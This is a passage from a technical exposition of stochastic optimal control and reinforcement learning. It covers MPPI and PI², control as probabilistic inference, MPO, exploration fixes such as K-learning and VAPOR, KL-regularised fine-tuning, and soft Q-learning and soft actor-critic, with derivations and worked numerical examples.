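Subtracting the lowest cost, 0.25, does not affect the weights, but it stops the computer from rounding all the exponentials to zero. The new controls are

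0.863 × 0.5 + 0.117 × 1.0 − 0.020 × 0.5 = 0.54

0.863 × 1.0 − 0.117 × 0.5 + 0.020 × 0.5 = 0.81

The new plan would take the cart to 1.35, at a cost of 0.42. The cart applies 0.54, and the next round starts from the plan (0.81, 0).

From then on the plan is nonzero, so the samples no longer come from the uncontrolled system. Williams and colleagues correct for this by adding λ Σ uₜvₜ/σ² to each trajectory's cost, where uₜ is the planned control, vₜ is that control after perturbation, and σ² is the noise variance. The added term favours samples closer to zero control, which restores the penalty for leaving the uncontrolled system.

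Kappen's derivation requires the control to enter the equations of motion linearly. Williams and colleagues allow any system they can simulate, including one modelled by a neural network, but their method computes only a fixed sequence of controls, the average of the Gibbs distribution over control sequences, and relies on constant replanning to respond to events. Averaging can also produce a bad plan. For example, if some good trajectories pass a tree on the left and others pass it on the right, their average may hit the tree.

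### When a few samples take all the weight

In the cart example, the best sample gets 86% of the weight. At λ = 10 it would get 36%, and the plan would only reach 0.52. At λ = 0.1 it would get all but about two parts in a billion, so the new plan would be a copy of one random sample, a problem called weight collapse. The theory uses an average over all possible paths, so an estimate based on one or two of them depends mostly on luck. Williams and colleagues found that when most samples have negligible weight, the plan jumps between solutions without settling.

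The number of runs needed grows roughly exponentially with the KL divergence. If the good paths come up once in 1,000 uncontrolled runs, as rarely as the exploit under its base policy, the divergence is again 6.9 nats, and it takes about 1,000 runs to see one.

Importance sampling reduces the problem by drawing trajectories from a distribution that is more likely to produce good ones, then multiplying each weight by the ratio of the trajectory's original probability to its new one. Kappen tested this on a wall with two wider openings, at a temperature of 0.1. With 100,000 uncontrolled trajectories from each starting point, some estimates of the cost-to-go were wrong by about 6, because the wall stopped most of the trajectories. When he guided the samples along the two best noise-free paths, the largest error was about 0.1 with 100 trajectories per starting point.

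MPPI samples controls around its previous plan, which can fail if a disturbance makes that plan useless. Williams and colleagues first gave their car a large constant penalty for any predicted position off the track. This worked in simulation but not on the real vehicle, because a strong bump could put nearly every sampled trajectory off the track and leave no useful weights. They then made the penalty smaller for positions further ahead in the plan. They also drew just under 1% of the samples around zero control so that the planner could start over.

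Williams and colleagues also changed the base distribution. In the original formula, λ determines both how sharply the weights favour low-cost trajectories and how heavily control is penalised. They separate these effects by centring the base on a fraction α of the current plan, where α = 0 gives the uncontrolled system and α = 1 gives the plan itself. Their driving settings imply α = 0.992, so the penalty was almost entirely for departing from the car's previous plan rather than from the uncontrolled system.

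### Learning to jump and driving on dirt

Theodorou and colleagues turned path integral control into a learning algorithm, policy improvement with path integrals, or PI². It perturbs the parameters of a movement, tries out each version, and averages the perturbations with exponential weights. It needs no model of the robot if the parameters describe a desired movement that a lower-level controller carries out. The weights are proportional to

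exp(−10 (S − lowest S) / (highest S − lowest S)).

This rule resets the temperature λ in every batch to match the spread of costs. That leaves one less setting to tune, but λ no longer puts a fixed weight on information.

In one test, simulated arms with 2, 10 or 50 joints had to pass through a given point while using little acceleration. PI² learned about ten times faster than three policy-gradient methods, which improve a policy by following an estimated slope of its expected cost. With 50 joints, its final cost was 2,800, compared with 19,500 to 27,000 for the others, even though the researchers tuned those methods' learning rates by hand for each task. A simulated robot dog with 12 joints also learned to jump a gap. It started from a hand-made jump that barely succeeded, and after about 30 trials it jumped roughly 15 cm further. Theodorou and colleagues also tried costs that broke the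 theory's rules on control costs, and PI² still worked well in several cases, so its practical success is weak evidence for the exact theory.

Williams and colleagues tested MPPI on a 22 kg, one-fifth-scale electric car on a dirt track 30 metres across. An onboard graphics processor replanned 40 times a second, using around a thousand or more simulated trajectories of about two seconds each. The simulations modelled the car's dynamics with either a physics-based formula or a small neural network, both fitted to 30 minutes of human driving. For comparison, the researchers ran the cross-entropy method, which gives equal weight to the best 20% of trajectories and none to the rest, in the same replanning loop with the same costs. The full experiment covered more than 1,700 laps. With the neural network, the shares of successful laps were as follows.

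| Target speed and direction | Exponential weights | Equal weights for the best 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 6 m/s, both directions | 100% | 100% |
| 8.5 m/s, counter-clockwise | 100% | 91% |
| 8.5 m/s, clockwise | 100% | 85% |
| 11 m/s, counter-clockwise | 100% | 66% |
| 11 m/s, clockwise | 76% | under 50% |

The cross-entropy method drove faster than MPPI, averaging 8.4 seconds a lap against 9.3 at the highest speed counter-clockwise, but it often hit the barriers. Williams and colleagues explain that it must include the whole top 20% of trajectories even when some of them leave the track, whereas MPPI's exponential weights give those trajectories almost no influence. They tested only one cut-off, so a stricter one might have done better. MPPI's failures in the last row came from its network model, which predicted sharper clockwise turns than the car really made, so the car didn't turn sharply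 enough. With the physics-based formula, MPPI completed fewer than half its laps at 11 m/s in either direction.

### Current uses in robotics

Faster graphics processors have made the method practical for machines that must react very quickly. According to *BC-MPPI* (2025), current versions evaluate thousands of trajectories in under a millisecond, which is fast enough for agile drones and legged robots. *GPU-Accelerated Barrier-Rate Guided MPPI Control for Tractor-Trailer Systems* (2025) applies the method to articulated vehicles, and *Sampling at Scale* (2026) applies it to planning for many robots at once. PI² is still used, for example in *Obstacle Avoidance using Dynamic Movement Primitives and Reinforcement Learning* (2025).

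*Model Predictive Path Integral Control as Preconditioned Gradient Descent* (2026) shows that, with Gaussian noise of fixed covariance, the MPPI update is a form of gradient descent. This result provides a rule for choosing the noise and guarantees that the updates make progress.

### Fine-tuning diffusion models

A diffusion model turns random noise into an image over many small steps. Developers often want to fine-tune a trained model so that its images score higher on a reward, such as how well they match a text prompt. *Is RL fine-tuning harder than regression?* (2025) connects this task to Kappen's control problem. The trained model is the uncontrolled system, fine-tuning adds a control to its drift, and the penalty is λ times the KL divergence between the fine-tuned and original models' distributions over paths. The aim is a Gibbs distribution over finished images, with the original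 model as the base.

Solving the control problem does not always produce that distribution, because control can change the steps but not the starting noise. From each starting point x₀, the tuned model samples from a Gibbs distribution with its own normalizing constant Z(x₀), so starting points that tend to lead to low-reward images still produce as many images as before. *Iterative Tilting for Diffusion Fine-Tuning* (2025) notes that the result is correct only if the finished image is independent of the starting noise. *Adjoint Matching* (2024) introduced a "memoryless" noise schedule, which adds enough noise during sampling to make the two independent.

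Kappen's formula is also hard to apply here because it needs a score for every sampled trajectory. *Gradient-Free Noise Optimization for Reward Alignment in Generative Models* (2026) points out that reward models usually judge clean images, while a trajectory cut short ends in a noisy one. Earlier work had introduced a quadratic penalty to mitigate "reward collapse". *Generalized Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models via Stochastic Control and FBSDEs* (2026) replaces it with a wider family of penalties, in which the KL divergence is the quadratic member. The other members let designers choose more freely which changes to penalise, but in general they lose the cancellation that made Kappen's equation linear.

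## Control as probabilistic inference

Path integral control weights each trajectory by the exponential of its negative cost. Statisticians use similar weights to infer what led to an observed outcome. Control as inference treats success as the observed outcome and infers which actions probably came before it.

### Success as an observation

Levine draws the Markov decision process as a graphical model, a diagram whose arrows show which random variables directly affect which others. The state and action at each step determine the probabilities of the next state. To bring in rewards, he adds a binary optimality variable Oₜ at each step, with

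p(Oₜ = 1 | sₜ, aₜ) = exp(r(sₜ, aₜ)).

The temperature here is 1, so a step counts as optimal with probability 1 if its reward is 0, 0.37 if its reward is −1, and 0.00005 if its reward is −10. Rewards can't be positive, because the probability would exceed 1, but a designer can subtract the highest possible reward from all of them without changing the resulting policy. The name "optimal" is loose, because the variable doesn't compare an action with its alternatives. Levine admits that the exponential may look arbitrary at first, and justifies it by the result it leads to.

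Suppose an observer learns that every optimality variable equals 1. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a trajectory τ is then

p(τ | O = 1) ∝ [ p(s₁) Π π0(aₜ|sₜ) p(sₜ₊₁|sₜ,aₜ) ] × exp(Σ r(sₜ,aₜ)).

The bracketed term is the trajectory's probability under the base policy π0, so this is a Gibbs distribution over trajectories. Levine uses a uniform π0, which loses no generality because one can add log π0(a|s) to the reward instead.

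### From messages to soft values

The policy is the probability of each action given the current state and success from now on. To compute it, Levine works backwards from the last step T with two quantities called messages:

βₜ(s,a) = p(Oₜ = … = O_T = 1 | s,a) and βₜ(s) = Σ π0(a|s) βₜ(s,a).

They are the chances of succeeding at every remaining step, from a given state and action or from a given state alone. At the last step, β(s,a) is exp(r(s,a)). At earlier steps,

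βₜ(s,a) = exp(r(s,a)) Σ p(s'|s,a) βₜ₊₁(s').

Bayes' rule then gives the policy as π0(a|s) βₜ(s,a)/βₜ(s). With Q(s,a) = log βₜ(s,a) and V(s) = log βₜ(s), these equations take a familiar form:

V(s) = log Σ π0(a|s) exp(Q(s,a))

π(a|s) = π0(a|s) exp(Q(s,a) − V(s)).

So V is the soft value and π is the Gibbs policy. The message βₜ(s) corresponds to Todorov's desirability z and also satisfies a linear equation. If each action leads to a single next state, taking logarithms of the recursion gives Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + V(s'), the Bellman equation with a soft maximum over actions. Soft Q-learning and soft actor-critic estimate such values from experience.

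### Conditioning on luck

When the next state is random, the recursion in logarithms is

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + log Σ p(s'|s,a) exp(V(s')).

The last term is a soft maximum over outcomes that the agent does not choose. Suppose the agent must choose between a sure reward of −1 and a gamble that pays 0 or −10 with equal probability, and that both options have the same base probability. The chance of success is exp(−1) = 0.368 for the sure reward and 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × exp(−10) = 0.500 for the gamble. Conditioning on success therefore picks the gamble with probability

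0.500 / (0.500 + 0.368) = 58%,

although the gamble's expected reward is −5.

This is sound as an inference about the past. Anyone who hears that a gambler succeeded should conclude that the gambler was lucky, here with a probability of 99.995%. But an agent deciding whether to gamble cannot control the outcome. Levine explains that exact conditioning gives the policy of an agent that could alter the dynamics, subject to a penalty equal to the KL divergence from the true dynamics. The penalty for forcing the good outcome is log 2 = 0.69 nats, so the gamble appears to be worth −0.69. Piray and Daw's linear model overvalued a gamble for the same reason.

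Increasing the possible loss from 10 to 1,000 hardly changes the choice. The agent still gambles 58% of the time, because exp(−10) was already close to zero. At a lower temperature, λ = 0.1, the agent does even worse, gambling 99.99% of the time. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes this optimism as an artifact of exact inference.

### Holding the dynamics fixed

Levine's remedy is variational inference, which replaces a distribution with the closest member of a simpler family. His family contains only trajectory distributions of the form

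q(τ) = p(s₁) Π π(aₜ|sₜ) p(sₜ₊₁|sₜ,aₜ).

The policy π can vary, but the dynamics are the true ones. The logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms, so for any such q,

log p(O = 1) = log E_q[ p(O = 1, τ)/q(τ) ] ≥ E_q[ log p(O = 1, τ) − log q(τ) ].

The dynamics appear in both terms on the right and cancel, which leaves

log p(O = 1) ≥ E_q[ Σ ( r(sₜ,aₜ) − log(π(aₜ|sₜ)/π0(aₜ|sₜ)) ) ].

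The right-hand side is the expected reward minus the KL divergence from the base policy, summed over the steps. With a uniform base policy, it equals the maximum entropy objective up to a constant. If exp(r/λ) replaces exp(r), multiplying through by λ makes the temperature λ the coefficient on the KL term, as is usual.

To maximize the bound, one again works backwards from the last step. The formulas for V and π stay the same, but the action value is now

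Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + Σ p(s'|s,a) V(s'),

with a plain average over next states.

| | Sure reward of −1 | Gamble between 0 and −10 |
|---|---|---|
| Value under exact conditioning | −1 | −0.69 |
| Choice probability under exact conditioning | 42% | 58% |
| Value with fixed dynamics | −1 | −5 |
| Choice probability with fixed dynamics | 98% | 2% |

The bound remains loose even at the best policy. In this example the log-probability of success is −0.83 and the highest value of the bound is −1.67. The 0.84-nat gap is the KL divergence between the best q and the exact posterior. To close it, q would have to change the odds of the gamble, which the variational family does not allow. Levine concedes that this is a slightly unsatisfying departure from standard inference.

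Lázaro-Gredilla, Ku and colleagues (2024), in *What type of inference is planning?*, argue that planning is a separate type of inference. They write each standard type as a maximization with the same reward and dynamics terms but a different entropy term. For exact planning, this term includes the entropy of the state transitions but not of the actions. On 5,000 small random problems, their approximate planning method beat exact versions of the standard types when outcomes were very random, but some of those types did better when outcomes were nearly certain. In six domains from a 2011 planning competition, four of them almost deterministic, their method clearly beat the strongest earlier one in the two noisier ones. The earlier method chooses a sequence of actions in advance, without allowing for later reactions to events.

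### Where the idea came from

Peter Dayan and Geoffrey Hinton cast reinforcement learning as a statistical fitting problem in 1997. In 2003 Hagai Attias planned by inferring the most probable explanation of reaching a goal. In 2006 Marc Toussaint and Amos Storkey put the policy into the model and fitted its parameters to make reward as likely as possible. Toussaint applied inference to robot trajectories in 2009, and later, with Konrad Rawlik and Sethu Vijayakumar, he treated stochastic control and reinforcement learning together as approximate inference.

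Ziebart's 2010 work uses causal entropy, the sum of each action's entropy given only the states and actions up to that point. Actions therefore cannot depend on future random outcomes. For a policy that depends only on the current state, this sum is the entropy term in Levine's corrected objective.

*Approximate Inference for Stochastic Planning in Factored Spaces* (2022) points out that researchers had used two approaches, "forward" and "backward", without distinguishing them. Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues equate the forward approach with finding the actions that make success most likely, and the backward approach with inferring actions given that they succeed.

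The framework also connects algorithms that look unrelated. In *Reinforcement Learning as Iterative and Amortised Inference*, Millidge, Seth and colleagues (2020) argue that MPPI and the cross-entropy method, the two planners that Williams and colleagues tested on a dirt track, differ only in how they define the probability of optimality. MPPI uses an exponential of the reward, while the cross-entropy method uses a cut-off.

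### Maximum a posteriori policy optimization

Expectation-maximization is a standard way to fit a statistical model with hidden variables. It alternates between inferring the hidden variables with the model fixed (the E-step) and refitting the model to what it inferred (the M-step). Abdolmaleki, Springenberg and colleagues (2018), in *Maximum a Posteriori Policy Optimisation*, apply it to control. Their algorithm, MPO, starts from the variational bound above, with the current policy πᵢ as the base, and repeats the following loop:

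1. Collect experience with πᵢ and add it to a store of past data.
2. Train a neural network on the stored data to estimate Q(s,a), the expected return after taking action a and then following πᵢ.
3. E-step: in each of a batch of stored states, sample several actions from πᵢ and weight them by exp(Q(s,a)/λ). The weighted samples represent the Gibbs policy q(a|s) ∝ πᵢ(a|s) exp(Q(s,a)/λ).
4. M-step: train the policy network to make the weighted actions more probable, by maximizing the average of log π(a|s) under q. Keep KL(πᵢ||π) below a limit.
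5. Use the new policy as πᵢ.

Because a suitable λ depends on the scale of the rewards, Abdolmaleki and colleagues do not set it by hand. They limit the average divergence of q from πᵢ to ε nats and find λ by minimizing

λε + λ E_s[ log E_a exp(Q(s,a)/λ) ],

where the inner average is over actions from πᵢ.

Suppose two actions are equally likely and have values 1 and 0, and the KL limit ε is 0.1. The E-step gives the better action a probability of 72%, with λ = 1.06. If the values were 100 and 0, λ would be 106 and the probability would still be 72%. If the M-step copied q exactly, the second round would raise the probability to 90% and the third to over 99.9%. The limit therefore slows the policy's change but does not keep it near its starting point, because the base is updated along with it. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, describes KL control with a fixed base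 as an E-step with no M-step.

The separate limit in the M-step guards against such a collapse. KL(πᵢ||π) becomes infinite if the new policy π assigns zero probability to an action that the old policy πᵢ still takes, whereas the E-step's KL(q||πᵢ) stays finite if q does the same. Abdolmaleki and colleagues found that the M-step limit made training much more stable.

They tested MPO on 18 simulated control tasks with the same settings. It needed fewer than 1,000 trajectories per task on average to reach its best performance. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a popular method that learns only from fresh data, was about ten times slower on several tasks. On an obstacle course for a two-legged walker, MPO matched PPO's final performance after about 70,000 trajectories, while PPO needed about a million. Much of that gain may come from reusing old data. A comparison with a variant that also reused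 old data is a better test of the inference method itself. This variant replaced the KL limits with a hand-set entropy bonus, and it performed well only when the researchers tuned the bonus for each task.

*V-MPO* (2019) adapts MPO to fresh data and conditions on the event that the new policy improves on the old one. *Follow the Winners* (2026), a paper on reinforcement fine-tuning, groups MPO with relative entropy policy search, an earlier expectation-maximization method. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026) analyses the simpler method of imitating successful attempts. This method conditions on a real event instead of an exponentiated reward, and gives a single policy update by Bayes' rule.

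### What the agent doesn't know

The model so far assumes that the agent knows the rewards and dynamics, or has good estimates of them. A learning agent often knows neither, and its actions determine what it learns about them. O'Donoghue, Osband and Ionescu (2020), in *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference*, object that control as inference does not account for this uncertainty. Its "posterior" probability that an action is optimal generally bears little relation to the probability that a Bayesian would compute from the data.

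In their example, an agent chooses repeatedly among N actions. The first gives a reward of 1, and the second gives either 2 every time or −2 every time, with equal probability. All the others give slightly less than 1. Trying the second action once shows which reward it gives. If the reward is 2, the agent keeps taking that action. If it is −2, the agent has received 3 less than it would have from the first action, and it never takes the second again.

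Soft Q-learning uses only the average reward, which is 0 for the second action. With ten actions, it tries that action about 4% of the time at λ = 1 and about once in 200,000 choices at λ = 0.1. O'Donoghue and colleagues compare methods by regret, the total reward lost relative to an agent that knew the best action from the start.

| Method | Average regret |
|---|---|
| Best possible | 1.5 |
| Thompson sampling | 2 |
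| K-learning | At most 2.2 |
| Soft Q-learning | Grows with N, even at the best temperature |

Thompson sampling draws one possible world at random from the agent's beliefs and acts as if it were the true one. K-learning, which O'Donoghue introduced in 2018, stays closer to Levine's framework. It also uses a Gibbs policy and a soft value, but it adds a bonus for unfamiliar actions:

K(s,a) = r̄(s,a) + σ²/(2λn(s,a)) + Σ p̄(s'|s,a) V(s').

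Here r̄ and p̄ are the agent's current estimates, n is the number of its visits to the state and action, and σ is a constant for the level of uncertainty. K-learning also changes λ on a fixed schedule.

The agent can calculate the single unknown action's value exactly, as λ log(0.5 exp(2/λ) + 0.5 exp(−2/λ)). At λ = 0.1 this is 1.93, so with ten actions the agent tries the unknown one 99.9% of the time. The formula has the same form as the optimistic backup that made Levine's exact agent gamble. But this agent averages over its own ignorance, so one bad result is enough to correct its optimism, whereas Levine's agent averaged over luck, which is drawn afresh each time, and so lost repeatedly.

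O'Donoghue and colleagues also tested the methods on DeepSea, a grid in which an agent finds the only reward by moving right at every step, with a small penalty for each move. Soft Q-learning's learning time grew exponentially with the size of the grid. Thompson sampling and K-learning worked on much larger grids, with either tables of values or neural networks. O'Donoghue and colleagues acknowledge that algorithms from the inference framework can perform extremely well where exploration is easy.

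### Repairs since 2020

*Probabilistic Inference in Reinforcement Learning Done Right* (Tarbouriech, Lattimore and O'Donoghue, 2023) replaces the exponential with the Bayesian probability that the optimal policy visits a given state and takes a given action there. The paper's example is a chain of L states whose last state gives a reward of +1 or −1, with equal probability. Each step along the chain gives a small negative reward, and the agent can leave at any point. Soft Q-learning leaves with probability one half at every state, so it needs on the order of 2^L attempts to reach the end. Choosing actions by their probability of being optimal, computed separately at each state, is just as slow. An agent that has already moved along the chain should take into account that doing so made sense only if the final reward is +1. Conditioning on this reduces the expected number of attempts to two.

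This probability is usually too hard to compute. Tarbouriech and colleagues approximate it with a method called VAPOR, which chooses visit probabilities d(s,a) to maximize

Σ d(s,a) [ r̄(s,a) + σ(s,a) √(−2 log d(s,a)) ],

where σ(s,a) measures the agent's uncertainty about that reward. The bonus favours spreading visits widely, but it vanishes where the agent has nothing left to learn. An ordinary entropy bonus at a fixed temperature never does. On 57 Atari games, a simplified version for neural networks matched the best score of a standard agent with about half as much play. Compared with the same agent with a fixed entropy bonus, it needed about two-thirds as much.

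*What Information Buys in Active Inference* (Kandemir and Çelikok, 2026) shows that the objection still holds for the original framework, whose regret on some problems grows in proportion to the number of episodes. K-learning and VAPOR guarantee slower growth on average over a prior. EUBRL, a 2026 method, guarantees it with high probability on every finite problem. All three methods add a term for the agent's uncertainty, and Kandemir and Çelikok found no such guarantee for control as inference without that kind of term.

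### Active inference

Active inference, which grew out of Karl Friston's work in neuroscience, also treats action as inference but represents goals differently. In *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference* (Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues, 2020), the agent has a distribution over preferred states in place of optimality variables. It chooses actions to minimize expected free energy, which differs from the free energy of bounded rationality. Expected free energy combines the KL divergence between predicted and preferred states with ambiguity, which is high when observations are likely to reveal little about the state. The standard scheme can guarantee reward-maximizing actions only when planning one step ahead, but a newer recursive scheme can do so over any finite horizon. *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* (2026) points out that control-as-inference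 methods lack a principled way to seek information, whereas active inference rewards information directly. Kandemir and Çelikok find that this reward for information fades too quickly. After N visits, the error in an estimated value shrinks like 1/√N but the expected information gain shrinks like 1/N, so the agent can stop exploring before it has found the best action. Taking the square root of the information gain corrects this. The corrected agent has no better guarantee than standard exploration methods when the reward is fixed, but it can do better than some of them when its goals change in response to its own data.

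### Fine-tuning as Bayesian updating

Developers often fine-tune a language model to maximize the expected reward r(x) of its texts x, minus λ times its KL divergence from the original model π0. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, treat π0 as a prior over texts and exp(r(x)/λ) as the evidence that x is good. The posterior is the Gibbs policy, and fine-tuning is variational inference, which looks for the network closest to this posterior.

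This reading gives a reason for the penalty. Without it, the best policy produces only the highest-scoring text, or a few texts tied for the highest score. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse and say it would happen even with a perfect reward and perfect exploration. They also argue that reinforcement learning is the wrong framework for fine-tuning, because maximizing reward without the penalty leads to this collapse, while other divergence-minimizing methods work without reinforcement learning. Since the two descriptions have the same optimum, the dispute is mainly about which targets and methods researchers should consider.

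The Bayesian description separates the choice of a target distribution from the method of reaching it. For example, a developer who wants a language model never to swear can define the target as the model's original distribution with all texts that contain swear words removed. The developer can then train a network to match this target, or leave the model unchanged and discard any output that contains a swear word. If the result is bad, either the target was wrong or the approximation was poor, and the two problems have different fixes.

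When a model writes a text alone, the dynamics are deterministic because each new word is just added to the text. Exact conditioning and the variational method therefore agree. But in a conversation, the user's replies are part of the dynamics. Weighting whole conversations by exp(r/λ) would also favour those in which the user happened to reply helpfully, as in Levine's optimism problem.

Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their account offers little guidance on choosing settings such as λ. Halving λ squares the evidence term, which is equivalent to observing the same evidence twice, and Bayes' rule does not determine how many times to count it. They also note that a reward model is only a proxy for what people want. In the earlier example of a rare exploit among three actions, exact inference at λ = 1 assigns the exploit a posterior probability of 95%.

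## Soft Q-learning and soft actor-critic

Control as inference gives formulas for the soft value and the Gibbs policy, but computing them exactly requires a model of the dynamics and a sum over every action. A robot learning by trial and error has no such model, and its motor commands are continuous. Soft Q-learning and soft actor-critic use neural networks to estimate the same quantities from experience.

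### The soft Bellman equation

Choosing an action at each step is the single decision with a price on information, with Q as the reward. With a discount γ and a temperature λ, the formulas that Levine derived for fixed dynamics become

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σ P(s'|s,a) V(s')

V(s) = λ log Σ π0(a|s) exp(Q(s,a)/λ)

π(a|s) = π0(a|s) exp((Q(s,a) − V(s))/λ).

The formulas for Q and V together make up the soft Bellman equation. *Reinforcement Learning with Deep Energy-Based Policies* (Haarnoja, Tang and colleagues, 2017) uses an entropy bonus instead of an explicit base policy. Its soft value is the log-sum-exp λ log Σ exp(Q(s,a)/λ), with an integral replacing the sum when actions are continuous.

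An agent can solve the equation by starting from any guess for Q and applying the two formulas repeatedly. If two tables of Q differ by at most ε in every entry, their soft values V also differ by at most ε, because raising every Q by ε multiplies the sum inside the logarithm by exp(ε/λ), which raises V by exactly ε. Averaging over next states can't enlarge the difference, and discounting multiplies it by γ. Each round therefore multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so the process converges to the only Q that satisfies the equation. At γ = 0.99, halving the error takes at most 69 rounds.

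Unlike in Todorov's KL control, the penalty applies only to actions, and the agent averages over chance in the ordinary way. The cost is linearity. With z(s) = exp(V(s)/λ), the soft Bellman equation becomes

z(s) = Σ π0(a|s) exp(r(s,a)/λ) Π z(s')^(γP(s'|s,a)),

where the product runs over next states. This is linear in z only if each action leads to one certain next state and there is no discounting.

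### G-learning

In *Taming the Noise in Reinforcement Learning via Soft Updates*, Fox, Pakman and Tishby (2015) used the soft value to correct overestimation in Q-learning. Q-learning updates its estimates towards the reward plus the discounted maximum of Q in the next state. Early estimates are noisy, and the maximum tends to select the ones that are too high. Economists call this the winner's curse, after auctions in which the highest bidder is usually the one who most overestimated the prize's value.

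For example, suppose two actions are both worth 0, and each estimate is independently 1 too high or 1 too low with equal probability. The larger estimate is 1 in three cases out of four, so the maximum averages 0.5. With a uniform base policy, the soft value averages 0.22 at λ = 1 and 0.025 at λ = 10. But when the actions differ in value, a high temperature makes the soft value too low, because it gives too much weight to the bad ones. Fox and colleagues point out that the soft value changes continuously with temperature, so some intermediate temperature must give an unbiased update.

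G-learning stores a table G(s,a) and changes one entry after each observed step:

G(s,a) ← (1 − η) G(s,a) + η [ r + γλ log Σ π0(a'|s') exp(G(s',a')/λ) ].

Here η is the learning rate, and the signs are reversed from the original, which minimizes costs. The base policy stays fixed and can express soft prior knowledge, such as that walking into a wall is usually a mistake.

The temperature λ falls as data accumulate. Fox and colleagues set 1/λ = kt, where t counts the updates and k is a constant they chose from five short trial runs. At k = 0.0001, λ is 10 after 1,000 updates and 0.04 after 250,000. At first the agent gives its estimates little weight and updates them almost as if it would follow the base policy. Later it gives them more weight, and the update approaches that of ordinary Q-learning. In the limit the penalty vanishes, so the base policy affects the course of learning but not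 the final policy.

Fox and colleagues tested the method on an 8-by-8 grid where moves sometimes slipped sideways, running each algorithm 100 times. When the cost of each step was noisy, G-learning reached accurate values and good policies faster than Q-learning and several variants designed to reduce its bias. They were surprised that even an algorithm that always updated towards the uniform policy, and eventually settled on the wrong values, did better than Q-learning early on.

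They also tested an agent that had to walk along the edge of a cliff while taking a random action 10% of the time. Q-learning found the shortest path, right at the edge, and kept falling off. G-learning kept its distance early in training. Near the edge, ruling out downward moves has a high information cost, while further away the agent can act almost at random without harm.

### Soft Q-learning

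G-learning stores its values in a table and sums over a short list of actions. Haarnoja and colleagues' soft Q-learning extends the idea to continuous actions by training two neural networks. One estimates Q(s,a) and is trained on stored experience to reduce the squared difference between Q(s,a) and r + γV(s'). The other, a sampling network, takes a state and random noise and outputs an action.

The soft value requires an integral over all actions, which the algorithm estimates by drawing actions from some distribution q and computing

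V(s) ≈ λ log [ average of exp(Q(s,a)/λ) / q(a) ].

Uniform sampling works with a few motors, but with many motors almost all the samples are poor actions. The Gibbs policy would be the ideal q because the ratio would be the same for every sample, but drawing from it is the problem the sampling network is meant to solve.

The algorithm trains this network with Stein variational gradient descent. It draws a batch of actions, moves them towards higher Q, and pushes nearby actions apart with a force proportional to λ. The push spreads the actions over all the good regions. Without it, they would collapse onto the best action, and the method would closely resemble deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), which learns a single action for each state.

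The sampling network can also supply the samples for the value estimate, but this requires computing the probability density of its outputs. That calculation usually fails early in training, so the algorithm starts with uniform samples and switches to the network's samples later. Convergence also depends on how closely the network matches the Gibbs policy.

The experiments used tasks with several good options. In one, a point was surrounded by four equally good goals. Soft Q-learning learned to visit all of them, while DDPG settled on one. In another, a simulated swimming snake earned reward for speed in either direction, but only the forward direction had a finish line with a large bonus. Every soft Q-learning run learned to swim forward, compared with 80% of DDPG runs. In a maze with one blocked passage, every soft Q-learning run found the open one, compared with 60% for DDPG. Both algorithms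 received extra exploration noise, so a lack of randomness doesn't explain DDPG's failures. However, Haarnoja and colleagues built these tasks to reward keeping options open, so the results don't show how often ordinary tasks do.

### Soft actor-critic, one loss at a time

Soft actor-critic (SAC) replaces the sampling network with a policy whose density is easy to compute. *Soft Actor-Critic* (Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues, 2018) introduced the method, and *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications* (Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues, 2018) gave it the form in common use. The actor is the policy network, and the critics are networks that estimate Q. In SAC, Q is the value of following the current actor, with its limitations, whereas in soft Q-learning it is the value of acting optimally.

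**The critics.** After a step from s to s' with reward r, SAC draws a new action a' from the current actor and computes the target

y = r + γ [ min(Q₁(s',a'), Q₂(s',a')) − λ log π(a'|s') ].

SAC then trains each critic to reduce its squared error against y. Using the lower of two separately trained critics' estimates counteracts the overestimation that arises when the policy favours actions whose estimated values are too high by chance. The target uses copies of the critics that move 0.5% of the way towards the current critics at each update, so it changes slowly as the critics learn. Each update uses 256 transitions from a replay buffer that holds up to a million. Because SAC samples a' from the current policy, it can learn from actions that an older policy chose.

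**The actor.** For each state, the actor outputs the mean μ and standard deviation σ of a Gaussian for every motor. SAC draws u = μ + σε, where ε is standard Gaussian noise, and squashes the result into the allowed range with a = tanh(u), which lies between −1 and 1. The log-density needs a correction for the squashing:

log π(a|s) = log N(u; μ, σ) − Σ log(1 − tanh²(u)).

The actor's loss is the average of λ log π(a|s) − Q(s,a), where Q is the lower of the two critics' estimates. (The pseudocode in *Reinforcement Learning* uses the average of the two.) As in the single decision, minimizing this loss finds the squashed Gaussian policy with the smallest KL divergence from the Gibbs policy. Since a is a smooth function of μ and σ, SAC can backpropagate the critic's gradient through the action to the actor.

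Haarnoja and colleagues prove that alternating exact versions of these two steps never lowers the soft value and converges to the best policy in the allowed family. The proof assumes a finite set of actions and a table of exact values, so it doesn't cover neural networks. Soft Q-learning was built to represent several separate good actions, but the Gaussian policy will usually concentrate on one of them, because this direction of the KL divergence heavily penalises putting probability where the Gibbs policy has little.

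The original version of soft actor-critic required tuning the reward scale for each task. Its experiments multiplied rewards by 5 on four tasks and by 10 and 20 on two others, which is equivalent to temperatures of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05 respectively. The policy stayed almost uniform if the rewards were too small, and became nearly deterministic too early and settled on a poor solution if they were too large.

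The later version sets a target entropy H̄ and adjusts λ by minimizing the average of

−λ log π(a|s) − λH̄.

The temperature λ falls when the policy is more random than the target and rises when it is less random. It is the Lagrange multiplier for an entropy constraint, much as MPO's temperature is for its limit on KL divergence. The constraint applies to the average over states, so the policy can be less random in states where precision matters and more random in others.

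The usual entropy target is −1 nat per motor. Entropy can be negative for continuous actions because a density can exceed 1. A uniform distribution over the full range from −1 to 1 has an entropy of 0.69 nats, while one with an entropy of −1 nat covers a width of 0.37, about 18% of the range. Ben You's *Regularization of Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms with Automatic Temperature Adjustment* (2023) reworks the derivation to correct what it calls ambiguities and defects in the original, particularly in the recursive definition of Q.

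### One update with numbers

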